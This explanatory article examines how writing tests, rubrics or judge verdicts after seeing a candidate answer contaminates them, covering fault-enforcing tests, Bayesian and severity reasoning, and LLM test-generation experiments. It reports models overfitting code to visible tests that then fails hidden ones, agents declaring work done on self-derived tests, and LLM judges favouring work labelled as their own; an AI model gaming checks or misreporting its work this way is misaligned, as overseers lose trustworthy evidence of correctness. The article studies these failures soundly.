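# How seeing the candidate answer first contaminates the checks written for it

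## What checks are and why their timing matters

A check is anything that determines whether a piece of work, called the candidate, is good enough. Examples are an automated test of a program, a marking scheme for an essay, and a reviewer's verdict. A check should measure the candidate against the task description, which states what somebody wanted without reference to any candidate.

People and AI models that write checks often read the candidate first. They then have two accounts of the right answer, the task description and the candidate, and the candidate may be wrong. Exposure means having the candidate in view while writing the check or, for a model, having it in context (the text the model works from). If the check's content then depends on the candidate, it is a fitted check. A fitted check can pass a wrong candidate because it contains the same mistake, or fail a correct candidate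 that solves the task differently because it requires some incidental feature of the one its author read.

### Tests, rubrics and judges

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value, which the test's author says is right. The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing*, published by the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which certifies professional testers, says that a test passes if the actual result matches the expected one and fails otherwise. This rule applies even if the expected value is wrong. The glossary also allows the expected value to come from the specification "or another source". This causes a problem when the other source is the program itself, because the test then compares the program with a copy of its own behaviour.

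Software researchers call the source of expected values the test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define it as a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect. Good oracles are scarce. Tools can generate test inputs by the thousand, but knowing the right output for each one takes a detailed specification or a person who understands the system. To say what a good oracle would be, Barr and colleagues imagine an ideal one, G, that always gives the right answer, and compare any real oracle D with it. Writing *a* for a piece of observed behaviour (an input together with the output it produced):

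- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a): whatever D accepts is right.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a): whatever is right, D accepts.

A check is unsound if it passes a wrong candidate and incomplete if it fails a correct one. A fitted check can be both, and its errors can go unnoticed for a long time because, as Barr and colleagues point out, nobody has the ground truth G except in trivial cases.

Essays, medical advice and research summaries have no single right output to compare with. For these, evaluators use a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement and follow its spread to AI, where a judge, often itself a language model, applies the criteria to a response. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the usual arithmetic. Each criterion *i* carries a weight wᵢ, the judge decides whether the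 response satisfies it (sᵢ = 1) or not (sᵢ = 0), and

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights).

A judge can also score a response with no rubric at all, in which case the verdict is the whole check.

Chen and colleagues distinguish rubric criteria grounded in the task, in outside knowledge such as legal statutes, and in existing model outputs. The last group includes criteria designed to bring out differences between candidate responses. Writing criteria of this last kind involves seeing model outputs, so whether that exposure does harm can't be settled by definition.

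### An order of exactly 50

Suppose a shop wants orders of 50 or more to ship free, and smaller orders to pay a fee of 5. A programmer writes:

```
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The program is wrong only for an order of exactly 50, which it charges 5 instead of nothing. Replacing `>` with `>=` corrects it. Mistakes like this are common. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024) recommends testing at boundaries because developers are more likely to make errors there, typically by placing the boundary just above or below the intended position.

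Suppose two testers each write a test for an order of 50. The first reads the program, sees from the `>` sign that 50 must be greater than 50 to qualify, which it isn't, and writes down an expected fee of 5. The second reads the task description and writes down 0. The faulty program outputs 5, so the first test passes and the second fails. The corrected program outputs 0, which reverses the results.

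Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, classify tests by exactly this pair of runs. Two more tests, for an order of 80, fill in the remaining outcomes:

| Test | Faulty program (`>`) | Corrected program (`>=`) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 50, expect 0 | fails | passes | fault-revealing |
| Order of 50, expect 5 | passes | fails | fault-enforcing |
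| Order of 80, expect 0 | passes | passes | weak |
| Order of 80, expect 5 | fails | fails | invalid |

The third test is correct and would catch a program that never gave free shipping. It is labeled "weak" here because it doesn't detect this fault. The labels describe a test relative to one particular fault and one particular correction.

The fault-enforcing test is the dangerous one, and part of the danger is that it looks healthy. When it joins the project's other tests, everything passes and nobody gets a warning. As Charoosaei and colleagues explain, the cost arrives later, when somebody fixes the fault. The test then fails on correct code, and a developer has to work out whether the fix broke something or the test was wrong all along. A developer in a hurry could easily undo the fix. (In their experiments, which planted faults such as swapped comparison operators in real projects,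 fault-enforcing tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones several times over.)

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) distinguishes triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault when it runs the program on an input where its output differs from the correct program's. To detect the fault, the test must also fail on the faulty program and pass on the correct one. A fault-enforcing test comes close to being useful because it triggers the fault, but it expects the faulty output, so it passes. Reading a program can therefore help a tester choose inputs (the `50` in the code makes the boundary easy to spot) while leading them to write the wrong expected values.

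But the table contains only one correct program, so it can't show whether a test wrongly rejects other correct programs. Suppose the task description also says that the program must refuse negative totals, and the candidate does so with the message "Total must be positive". A tester who has read the code writes a test that requires those exact words. The faulty program and its corrected version, which keeps the message, both pass, so the test counts as weak and appears harmless. But another programmer's correct solution fails the test because its message is "Invalid total". Catching this harm requires several different correct candidates.

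Rubrics can also copy errors from the candidate. Suppose the candidate is a help page that wrongly says "orders over 50 ship free", and someone uses it to draft the criterion "states that orders over 50 ship free". The judge then awards the points to that page and withholds them from a page that gives the shop's actual policy.

Timing matters because it determines whether a check's author could have seen the candidate. ISTQB divides test techniques into black-box ones, which derive tests from the specified behaviour, and white-box ones, which derive them from the program's internal structure and so can only be used once that structure has been designed or built. Writing a check before the candidate exists is a convenient way to guarantee that it copies nothing from the candidate, though a check written afterwards may still be clean if its author never saw the candidate.

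### Why a check comes out lenient

Exposure to the candidate answer is one of three causes of lenient checks, and the three call for different remedies. Konstantinou and colleagues studied a single language model that writes code and then writes tests for it in the same conversation. Such a model generates each piece of text based on everything before it, so any faulty code becomes part of the input for the tests.

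A tester who never opens the shipping program can still misread "50 or more" as "more than 50", just as the programmer did, and write a test identical to the one copied from the code. Hiding the candidate does not prevent this kind of shared error. It is a particular worry when two copies of one model write the code and the tests, since they are likely to misread the same sentences. Konstantinou and colleagues can partly separate the two causes, because they also had the same model write tests in a fresh conversation containing only the task description. Those tests caught more faults (25% against 14%). Any misreading the model makes consistently would affect both sets of tests, so the gap is good evidence that seeing the code does additional harm.

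The remaining cause is a wish to see the candidate pass. A programmer with a deadline notices the fee of 5 at exactly 50 and decides that "50 or more" was probably loose wording. Whether or not AI judges wish for anything, their scores measurably change when they take the work to be their own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models score sets of story constraints chosen from a common pool, so writing style couldn't reveal who had chosen them. The models' preference for their own selections disappeared when authorship was hidden, but when labels were attached, they scored selections marked as their own higher and those marked as another's lower, whoever had actually made them. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports a related shift in how models judge the same action when the context implies that they took it. The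 shift was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions, where it matters most. Exposure can't explain either result, since the judge reads the same content under both conditions.

These causes usually occur together. A programmer testing their own program has seen the code, brings the same misunderstandings to the tests, and wants to finish. ISTQB ranks testers by independence, from the author, through colleagues on the same team and testers elsewhere in the organisation, to outsiders. That ranking mostly addresses shared errors and motives. Even an outside tester is exposed to the code if they read it before choosing expected values, whereas the programmer can avoid that exposure by writing the tests first. ISTQB also warns that independence doesn't replace familiarity, because developers find many defects in their own code efficiently.

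Exposure is the easiest of the three causes to remove, because it depends only on who sees which file and when. It's also the easiest to study, because researchers can show the candidate to some check writers, withhold it from others, and compare their checks.

### The leak in the opposite direction

Information can also flow from the check to the candidate. Suppose a programmer knows that the only tests are an order of 80, which should ship free, and an order of 20, which should be charged 5 for shipping. The programmer can pass both with a program that returns 0 for 80 and 5 for everything else. The two tests are correct, though limited, and the candidate has been fitted to them.

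*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "test overfitting" for code that passes the tests its author could see but fails hidden ones. In one example, Django, a framework for building websites, displayed certain stored data in the wrong notation. A model's first fix failed a test generated from the bug report. The model was then shown that test and wrote a second fix that passed it. But the second fix failed the hidden tests, which came from the developers' own fix. Those tests included data that could not be converted to the right notation and should have been displayed unchanged, and the model's code replaced it with a blank placeholder.

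It is harder to say how often seeing the tests causes such failures. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, revised its failing repairs with the tests in view, 22 repairs then passed those tests, but 14 of the 22 failed the hidden tests. When it couldn't see the tests and was told only whether it had passed, 14 repairs passed, and 8 of those failed the hidden tests. The samples are tiny, and these were presumably harder bugs to begin with. Ahmed and colleagues also did not try to separate failures caused by narrow code from those caused by poor tests.

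Hiding the candidate from the check writer guards against exposure, but preventing overfitting requires hiding the checks from the candidate's author. Writing tests first and then giving them to the programmer therefore prevents exposure but still allows overfitting.

### One model, one conversation

When different people wrote a program and its tests, the two were partly separated by accident. AI coding agents, which edit files and run programs on their own, have removed much of that separation by writing both. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) examined agents that were repairing reported bugs and could choose whether to write tests. Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, wrote a test file in 83.6% of tasks. Yet telling agents to write more or fewer tests made no statistically significant difference to how many bugs any of the four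 models compared fixed. Exposure to the candidate fix might be part of the reason, but the result is weak evidence for that, because agents didn't always follow the instruction and also used tests just to print values and see what a program was doing.

Anthropic's *Best practices*, its guide to the coding agent Claude Code, recommends reviewing code in a fresh context because Claude then "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". It also suggests having one Claude write the tests and another write code to pass them. This keeps the code from influencing the tests, but the second Claude can still tailor its code to them. Course slides from UT Austin similarly warn that when a model reviews its own change in the conversation where it made it, its earlier choices remain in context and "agreement is the easy continuation".

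The stakes are higher for an agent than for a person, because a check often determines when the agent stops. Anthropic advises users to give Claude a check that returns pass or fail, so that it can work, run the check, read the result and repeat until the check passes. If the test for the order of 50 is derived from the task, it will fail until the agent changes `>` to `>=`. If the agent instead writes the program first and takes the expected fee of 5 from its own `>`, the test passes on the first run and the agent reports that the work is done.

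## How much a passed check proves when its author saw the answer

A pass is evidence for a candidate only to the extent that a wrong candidate would have failed. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a passing candidate is right, based on three numbers: the share of all candidates that are right, the rate at which right ones pass, and the rate at which wrong ones pass.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 candidates are right and 95% of those pass, which makes 665. If 30% of the 300 wrong ones pass as well, that adds 90. A candidate that has passed is then right with probability 665/(665 + 90), or about 0.88, up from 0.70. Here is the same calculation for checks that let more wrong candidates through:

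| Wrong candidates that pass | Probability of being right after a pass | Probability of being right after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 95% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the bottom row, right and wrong candidates pass equally often, so neither a pass nor a failure changes how likely a candidate is to be right. Copying a check's expected values from the program's own output has this effect, because the program then passes whether it is right or wrong.

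Adding more tests doesn't help if their expected values come from the program's own output, because the program is bound to pass them all. An agent's report of forty such passes is no more evidence than a report of one. By contrast, if two tests each pass 30% of wrong programs, and a wrong program's result on one has no bearing on its result on the other, then passing both raises the probability that the program is correct from 0.70 to about 0.96.

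A pass can even be evidence against a candidate. Fitted checks sometimes fail correct programs, for instance by requiring the exact wording of an error message. If 60% of correct candidates pass and 80% of incorrect ones do, a pass lowers the probability that a candidate is correct from 0.70 to 0.64.

The pass rates in the table describe a method of writing tests, and a finished test can behave differently. The tester who read `>` in the shipping program wrote down a fee of 5 for an order of exactly 50, and the corrected program fails that test. If the tester had started from the corrected program, they would have read `>=`, written down 0, and seen a pass again. Their method passes every program they apply it to. Someone who is told only that the tests pass has to reason from the method. Reading the test beside the task description would let them see that the 5 is wrong.

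### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long argued over whether evidence supports a theory less if the theorist already knew about it when devising the theory. In the 1840s William Whewell gave special weight to correct predictions of surprising facts, while John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only the ignorant. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) defines a hypothesis as accommodating data if someone designed it to fit them, and as predicting them if the fit was discovered afterwards.

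The analogy with fitted checks differs in one respect: scientists adjust the theory under test to fit the evidence, while someone writing a fitted check adjusts the evidence to fit the answer under test. In both cases someone has made the two agree, and the dispute is about how much that agreement proves.

By Giere's 1984 argument, a passed check proves nothing if its author saw the answer, because facts used to build a hypothesis "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Colin Howson replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), that a hypothesis has a fixed content, which a fact either contradicts or doesn't, whatever the theorist knew. In his example, someone draws many tickets from an urn of black and white tickets in unknown proportion, returning each one. They find that 40% of the draws are black and conclude that about 40%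 of the urn is black. The draws support that conclusion well even though it was based on them. John Maynard Keynes had already called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" in 1921. On this view, only the logical relation between evidence and hypothesis counts, together with any independent grounds for the hypothesis.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher makes that view look incomplete. One person watches 99 coin flips, writes down the irregular results, and predicts heads on the 100th. Another person writes down the same 100 results before any flips, and the first 99 turn out right. The hypothesis and the data are identical, yet most people would trust the second person's prediction for flip 100 far more. The first person only copied the 99 results, but the second had a (1/2)⁹⁹ chance of guessing them by luck, and so almost certainly has some reliable method.

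Marc Lange then changed one detail, making the 99 flips alternate strictly between tails and heads. The two forecasts now seem about equally good, because anybody can see the pattern. This suggests that prediction matters as a sign of something the onlooker can't inspect directly, such as the reliability of the method. Dellsén calls views of this kind weak predictivism and describes them as widely accepted.

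Weak predictivism fits the testing case well. Suppose a tester works out forty expected values from the task description alone, and the program's output matches all forty. That would be a strange coincidence unless the values were right or the tester and the program's author had misread the task in the same way. If the tester took the values from the program, the copying is enough to explain the match.

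Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, trace the danger of accommodation to overfitting, which means matching the accidents of one data set along with its real pattern. They imagine two scientists. Penny forms a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie sees all the data before proposing anything. One way to compare their theories is Akaike's criterion, which scores a model as

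log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, so flexibility lowers the score. If somebody can compute both scores, or if the two theories turn out to be the same, then knowing who saw which data adds nothing. If the theories or the methods behind them are unknown, Penny's success is some evidence that she didn't overfit. The same goes for a manager who sees only that a program passed its tests: whether the tests' author had read the program is important information. It matters much less to a reviewer who compares every expected value with the task description.

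In most of these accounts, it doesn't matter in itself whether the evidence was known before the theory. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, gives the example of the drift of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers knew about the drift before general relativity, but it still supports the theory because Einstein didn't use it in constructing the theory. Philosophers call such evidence use-novel.

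Worrall also argues that evidence used to build a theory can support a detail of that theory, but only for someone who already accepts the rest of it. A physicist who accepts that light is a wave can measure the bright and dark fringes that sodium light produces and calculate its wavelength from them. The fringes are excellent evidence for that wavelength if the wave theory is right, but they do little to support the theory itself. Similarly, a creationist can look at the fossil record and infer that God decorated the rocks with fossil-like shapes, but the fossils support this only for somebody who already accepts creationism. The expected fee of 5 has the same defect. It comes from the program's `>`, so trusting it means assuming that the program is right, which the test was supposed to check.

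Alan Musgrave objected that if two scientists reached the same theory by different routes, the same evidence would support it for one but not the other. Worrall avoids this problem in his developed view, where support depends on whether anybody *needed* the evidence to arrive at the theory, regardless of what a particular scientist used. His view is therefore about logical relations, which makes it closer to Keynes and Howson than its emphasis on novelty suggests.

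### Severe tests

Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, attributes the problem to how easy the test was to pass. A hypothesis H passes a severe test if the data fit H and, with very high probability, the test would have produced a worse fit if H were false. If H is "this candidate is right", the severity of a pass is one minus the rate at which wrong candidates pass, which gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.05 for the three rows of the table. Unlike the Bayesian calculation, this calculation doesn't require a guess about how many candidates were right to begin with.

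When the data helped to produce the hypothesis, Mayo computes severity for the whole procedure, including the rule that led from data to hypothesis. Two of her cases show why:

- Marsha lays a tape measure along her desk, reads 150, and concludes that the desk is 150 cm long, give or take 1 cm.
- A researcher keeps collecting data until the usual 95% confidence interval for some effect excludes zero, then announces that the effect is real. With normally distributed data this is certain to happen eventually, even if the effect is exactly zero.

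Marsha and the researcher were both sure to reach a conclusion, and both used the data to reach it. But Marsha will rarely report a false length, while the researcher has a high chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist.

Hitchcock and Sober objected that the severity rule can't tell such cases apart. On one interpretation, it condemns Marsha, because she would have reported a length that fitted her measurement whatever the desk's size. On the other, it ignores how people choose their hypotheses and so passes the bad cases. Mayo replies that the first interpretation uses the chance of passing some hypothesis instead of the chance of passing a false one. If the desk had been 200 cm long, Marsha would probably have reported 200 cm, as a good measurement should. The second interpretation leaves out the procedure, which is what needs judging.

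Mayo's reply applies directly to tests. A tester who copies a program's outputs as the expected values is like the researcher, because the test will pass whether or not the program is correct. A tester who reads the program, notices that something changes at 50, and looks up the fee for an order of 50 in the task description is like Marsha. The expected fee comes from the task description, so a wrong program can still fail.

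### When a late check loses nothing

Seeing the answer first doesn't weaken a check if the task alone would have led to it. Suppose a tester who has seen the program writes a test that expects a fee of 0, and a colleague who never opened the program would have written the same test. The two tests pass and fail the same programs, so it would be odd to give one less weight.

Seeing the program does harm if a different program would have led the tester to a different expected value. If the program influences only the choice of inputs, seeing it can help, because fewer wrong programs may then pass. Writing the checks first is an imperfect safeguard, because the programmer may already be planning the mistaken `>`.

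Asking late testers whether the code influenced them is not a reliable substitute for the safeguard, because they may not know. Some philosophers define novelty by what a theorist knew instead of what the theorist used, because people can tailor a theory to a known fact without realising it.

Writing tests after the code has one advantage, because a programmer can't overfit to tests that nobody has written yet. Dellsén similarly argues that accommodated data, which were known before the hypothesis was built to fit them, are less likely to be fraudulent, because nobody can fake data to suit a hypothesis that hasn't been thought of yet.

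### How far dependence can raise the pass rate

Imagine many programs for the same task, each with its own suite of n tests. Run every program on its own suite and average the pass rates. Then shuffle the suites, so that each program meets a suite with no connection to it, and average again. If the suites depend only on the task, the two averages should agree apart from chance. (Swapping suites like this is also a practical way to measure leakage.)

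Information theory gives an upper limit on the difference that depends on the mutual information I between program and suite. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and it is zero when they are independent. Its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used, and the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds carries about 0.69 nats.

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extending a result by Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, compare a pair of linked quantities X and Y with a pair drawn independently, X̄ and Ȳ. For a score f computed from each pair,

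|E f(X, Y) − E f(X̄, Ȳ)| ≤ √(2σ² I(X; Y)),

where E means the average and σ limits how widely the score spreads. (Formally, the score must be σ-sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more likely than a normal distribution with standard deviation σ would allow.) A single 0/1 result has σ = 1/2. For a given program, the average of n independent results has σ = 1/(2√n). Substituting this gives

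|pass rate with own suite − pass rate with random suite| ≤ √(I / 2n).

With n = 50 tests and I = 1 nat, the expected difference is at most √(1/100) = 0.10. With I = 4 nats, it is at most 0.20. Four nats is less information than the answers to six yes-or-no questions with even odds, so a tester doesn't need to learn much about a program before the guarantee becomes weak.

For comparison, suppose a program's answers to fifty yes-or-no inputs vary from program to program like fair coin flips, and the tester copies all fifty as expected values. The program scores 100% on this suite and an average of 50% on one written by somebody else, a difference of 0.50. The mutual information is 50 × 0.69, or about 35 nats, which gives a bound of 0.59, a little above the actual difference.

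Xu and Raginsky consider a learning algorithm that picks a hypothesis after seeing the data, whereas here the tests are written after the program. Their inequality still applies because mutual information is symmetric and the proof uses only the joint distribution of the two variables.

The independence assumption is more of a problem. Xu and Raginsky's theorem treats the n data points as independent draws from one distribution, so across the whole collection of programs, knowing one test in a suite should reveal nothing about the others. A tester who misreads the task because of one `>` and writes ten tests based on that misreading breaks the assumption. Without independence, fifty tests that share a mistake may give no more protection than one. The pass rate still lies between 0 and 1, but the general inequality gives only a bound of √(I/2), which is 0.71 for I = 1 and exceeds 1 for I =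 4, where it rules nothing out.

Even when the assumptions hold, the bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. Mutual information includes every connection between program and suite, even harmless ones. If testers put the programmer's name in a comment, mutual information rises but no test result changes. The connection can also lower the pass rate, as when a tester looks for faults in the program. A difference of zero doesn't show that the tests are right. If every tester misreads "50 or more" in the same way, all the suites contain the same mistake, and shuffling them doesn't reveal it.

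The bound also concerns averages, so it only weakly limits the probability of rare disasters. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives a formula under which an outcome with probability δ under independent pairing can have a probability as high as I/(2 log(1/δ)) when the pair is linked. With I = 1 nat, the probability of a one-in-a-million accident could rise to 3.6%.

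### Claims chosen after seeing the data

Statisticians developed these bounds for the reverse case, in which the evidence is fixed and people fit their hypotheses to it. Standard theory assumes that researchers choose what to test before they see the data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) observes that in practice they explore the data, notice something, and test it on the same data. The reported significance levels don't account for this practice, which is called adaptive data analysis.

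Russo and Zou illustrate the problem with an analyst, Alice, who has measurements of 2,000 genes from 1,000 people and reports the gene whose activity correlates best with weight change. That gene ranked first partly by luck, so the correlation will tend to shrink in a new sample. If Alice had named the gene in advance, as preregistration requires, her choice would carry no information about the noise and the expected bias would be zero. If she instead picked the largest of 2,000 independent, normally distributed estimates whose true values were all zero, her choice would carry ln 2,000 ≈ 7.6 nats of information about the noise, and the average exaggeration would be at most √(2 × 7.6), or about 3.9 standard deviations. Russo and Zou note that for independent normal estimates, the actual average exaggeration approaches this bound as the number of estimates grows.

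Analysts can overfit data they never see. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Kaggle, which runs data analysis competitions. Entrants submit a model, receive its score on a hidden test set, and then submit an improved model. At the end, Kaggle scores the best entries on a second, unused test set, and this often reveals significant overfitting to the first. Entrants learned enough about the first set from their scores to fit their models to it.

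The standard remedy is to collect fresh data for every new question, but the amount needed then grows in proportion to the number of questions. Dwork and colleagues reduced that amount by using differential privacy, a technique for keeping the results of an analysis almost unchanged when any one person's data change. If the analyst sees only answers with a little random noise added, the data required grow roughly with the square root of the number of questions. Dwork and colleagues also describe a method that needs far less data still, but it runs too slowly to be practical for data with many attributes.

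*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) explains the principle behind this line of work, which is that limiting the information revealed by earlier stages controls the bias in later ones. When that information is an average, adding noise is a natural way to limit it. There is no obvious equivalent for a tester reading a program, and it is more practical to restrict which parts of the program the tester can see.

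## How faulty code shapes the tests a language model writes from it

A language model writes a test one token at a time, a token being a word, a number or a piece of either. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on all the text already in its context. Suppose that text includes the task description and the faulty shipping program, and the model has written a test as far as

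```
assert shipping_fee(50) ==
```

The next token is the expected value. The task description makes `0` more likely, and the program makes `5` more likely. Nothing in the calculation marks the program as possibly wrong. Most tests in the published code that models learn from also presumably agree with the program beside them, so matching the program is usually a good guess.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect on problem solving. They gave 11 models problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, sometimes with a wrong solution attached and an instruction to verify it first. With one wrong solution attached, most open-weight models (those anyone can download) scored roughly 10 to 20 percentage points lower on competition mathematics. The small model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on hard problems from one 2024 contest, while the much stronger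 GPT-5 fell only from 89% to 88%.

The new answers also resembled the wrong ones. In the Game of 24, a player combines four whole numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and each attempt can be represented as a tree of operations. After seeing a wrong attempt, models produced trees that were closer to it than those they produced from scratch. Labelling the attempt as wrong didn't remove the effect. Only some models recovered their full accuracy even when they had worked out for themselves that the attempt was wrong. A model writing tests is usually at a greater disadvantage, because nobody has told it that the program contains a fault.

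### Hiding the program from the test writer

Konstantinou and colleagues compared fresh and continued conversations as part of a larger experiment on this effect. They had five models each write ten programs per task, using tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP and the more demanding BigCodeBench, three public collections of Python exercises. The researchers kept only programs that gave a wrong output, dropped those that failed more than half of the collection's own tests, and for each task chose the one that failed the fewest. The experiment therefore used only faulty programs whose faults were fairly hard to find.

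The models then wrote tests for these programs from one of four starting points:

- the task description alone
- the task description and the program
- the program alone
- a continued conversation, in which the faulty program appeared as the model's own earlier reply.

Models could repair tests that didn't compile. Failing tests were kept, although many test-writing tools discard them. A set of tests counted as detecting the fault if at least one of its tests did. The collection's reference solution served as the correct program.

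The share of faults detected fell from about 25% to about 14%, and the table shows how this drop varied by model and condition. Each figure is the loss in percentage points relative to tests written from the task description alone. In the three middle columns, the prompts included the program and used techniques intended to improve the tests.

| Model | Task and program | Summary first | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-verification | Same conversation |
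|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |
| Average | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

(The averages come from the five rows above them. Konstantinou and colleagues state 13.4 for chain-of-thought and 11.7 for the same conversation, which their figures for the individual models don't support.)

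These losses are written with percent signs, but the arithmetic only works if they are percentage points. A fall from 25% to 14% is 11 percentage points, but 44% in relative terms. The losses also add up as percentage points should. Models that saw only the program lost 15.1 points on average, which equals the 13.2 lost by models that saw both the task and the program plus a further 1.9.

Once the models were shown the program, the task description contributed only that 1.9, and the difference wasn't statistically significant for any of the five models. They mostly followed the code even though they also had a correct description of the task.

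More careful prompting didn't help. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason about the expected behaviour before it writes the tests. Chain-of-verification has it write tests, answer questions meant to expose mistakes in them, and revise. Both leave the faulty program in the context, where it can influence the reasoning as well as the tests. The average loss was largest when the model was asked to summarise the program before writing tests, perhaps because an accurate summary describes the fault as intended behaviour.

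Konstantinou and colleagues found that the number of tests doesn't explain why the task-only tests did better. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain-of-verification and 4,374 from the task description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, doesn't explain the gap either. For the same model, it was 97.3% from the task description alone and 97.5% when the program was added. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, also found that coverage is an unreliable guide to bug detection when the code shown to the model may be faulty.

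The expected values are the most likely remaining explanation, especially because the task-only tests in many cases triggered the faults less often but detected more of them. But Konstantinou and colleagues didn't examine the expected values directly.

### Poor task descriptions, and the limits of good ones

Konstantinou and colleagues found that, on MBPP, tests written from a weakened task description alone still detected more faults than tests written with the program in view. The advantage was 14.0 points when the description lacked details, 11.6 when its wording was vaguer, and 10.6 when its syntax and formatting were altered. Some models even did better with a weakened description than with the original. The code might still be the better guide for real tasks, whose descriptions are often vague. MBPP consists of short introductory exercises that have been public for years, so models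 could probably guess the missing parts, but they would have more trouble guessing a shop's unwritten refund policy.

Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, had five models write expected values from written requirements without seeing any code. The values agreed more with the requirements than with the program. This fits the proposed mechanism, but the study covered only ten bugs. Ma also derived each requirement from the difference between the faulty and corrected code, so the requirements described exactly the behaviour at issue.

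Even an uncontaminated test writer misses most faults of this kind. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), the models' tests detected at most about 30% of the faults, although the models received inputs known to trigger those faults and explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour.

The earlier Bayesian calculation assumed that 70% of programs are right and that 95% of those pass. Under those assumptions, a program that passes is right with probability 0.72 if the tests catch 14% of wrong programs, and 0.75 if they catch 25%. Konstantinou and colleagues selected difficult faults, so both catch rates are lower than they would be for typical faults, but hiding the code from a weak test writer clearly doesn't produce a strong check.

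### Real bugs in Java projects

It is easy to infer what a short exercise is meant to do. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, instead used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects with a faulty and a corrected version of each program. They selected 318 methods (a method is a named piece of a program, like `shipping_fee`) from 17 projects. Eleven models wrote the tests, two of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 13 configurations in total.

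The prompt contained the method and parts of the surrounding code, but no separate task description. The experiment therefore measures what models infer about the intended behavior when their main evidence is the code and the names in it.

One of the bugs was in a Java method that compares two pieces of text. Java can store the text "abc" in several forms, and the method was supposed to treat two texts as equal whenever their characters matched. The faulty version used a built-in comparison that also requires both texts to be stored in the same form, so it reported that two copies of "abc" were different if they were stored in different forms. A model that saw this version wrote a test that required the wrong answer.

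Zhao and colleagues ran every test on both versions, the same pair of runs that Charoosaei and colleagues use for their labels. They call fault-enforcing tests "misguided" and fault-revealing ones "effective". These are the average shares of all the tests written:

| Version of the method shown | Fault-enforcing | Fault-revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| None | 1.62% | 2.52% |
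| Corrected | 0.46% | 8.51% |

The shares are small because most tests of a method never touch its fault. From the first row to the last, fault-enforcing tests become about one-eighth as common and fault-revealing ones nearly three times more common. Zhao and colleagues conclude that faulty code leads the model to write more tests that protect the bug and fewer that would expose it.

The second half of that conclusion depends on which condition the faulty method is compared with. A model that sees the corrected method can copy from it too, and copying correct behaviour yields fault-revealing tests. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, nobody testing a faulty program has the corrected version to show the model. The middle row, where the model saw only the method's surroundings, is closer to separation. Compared with that row, seeing the faulty method more than doubled the share of fault-enforcing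 tests but also slightly raised the share of fault-revealing ones.

Counting methods instead of tests does show a loss. On average, 45 of the 318 methods received at least one fault-revealing test when the model saw the faulty method, compared with 55 when it was hidden. Seeing the faulty method also raised the number of methods with at least one fault-enforcing test from 29 to 62. Models that saw it wrote slightly more fault-revealing tests, but these covered fewer bugs.

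Names provide much of the information that lets a model find a bug in a method it can't see and that nobody has described. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, asked four models whether given expected values were correct. When they replaced informative test and variable names with labels such as `test0` and `var0`, accuracy fell by up to 15 points.

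Their experiment also gave early evidence that faulty code misleads models. DeepSeek V3, for example, accepted 55% of correct expected values when shown correct code and 39% when shown faulty code. Part of that drop may have come from a general tendency to reject more values when the code was faulty, because the model also rejected 96% of incorrect values with faulty code, compared with 81% with correct code.

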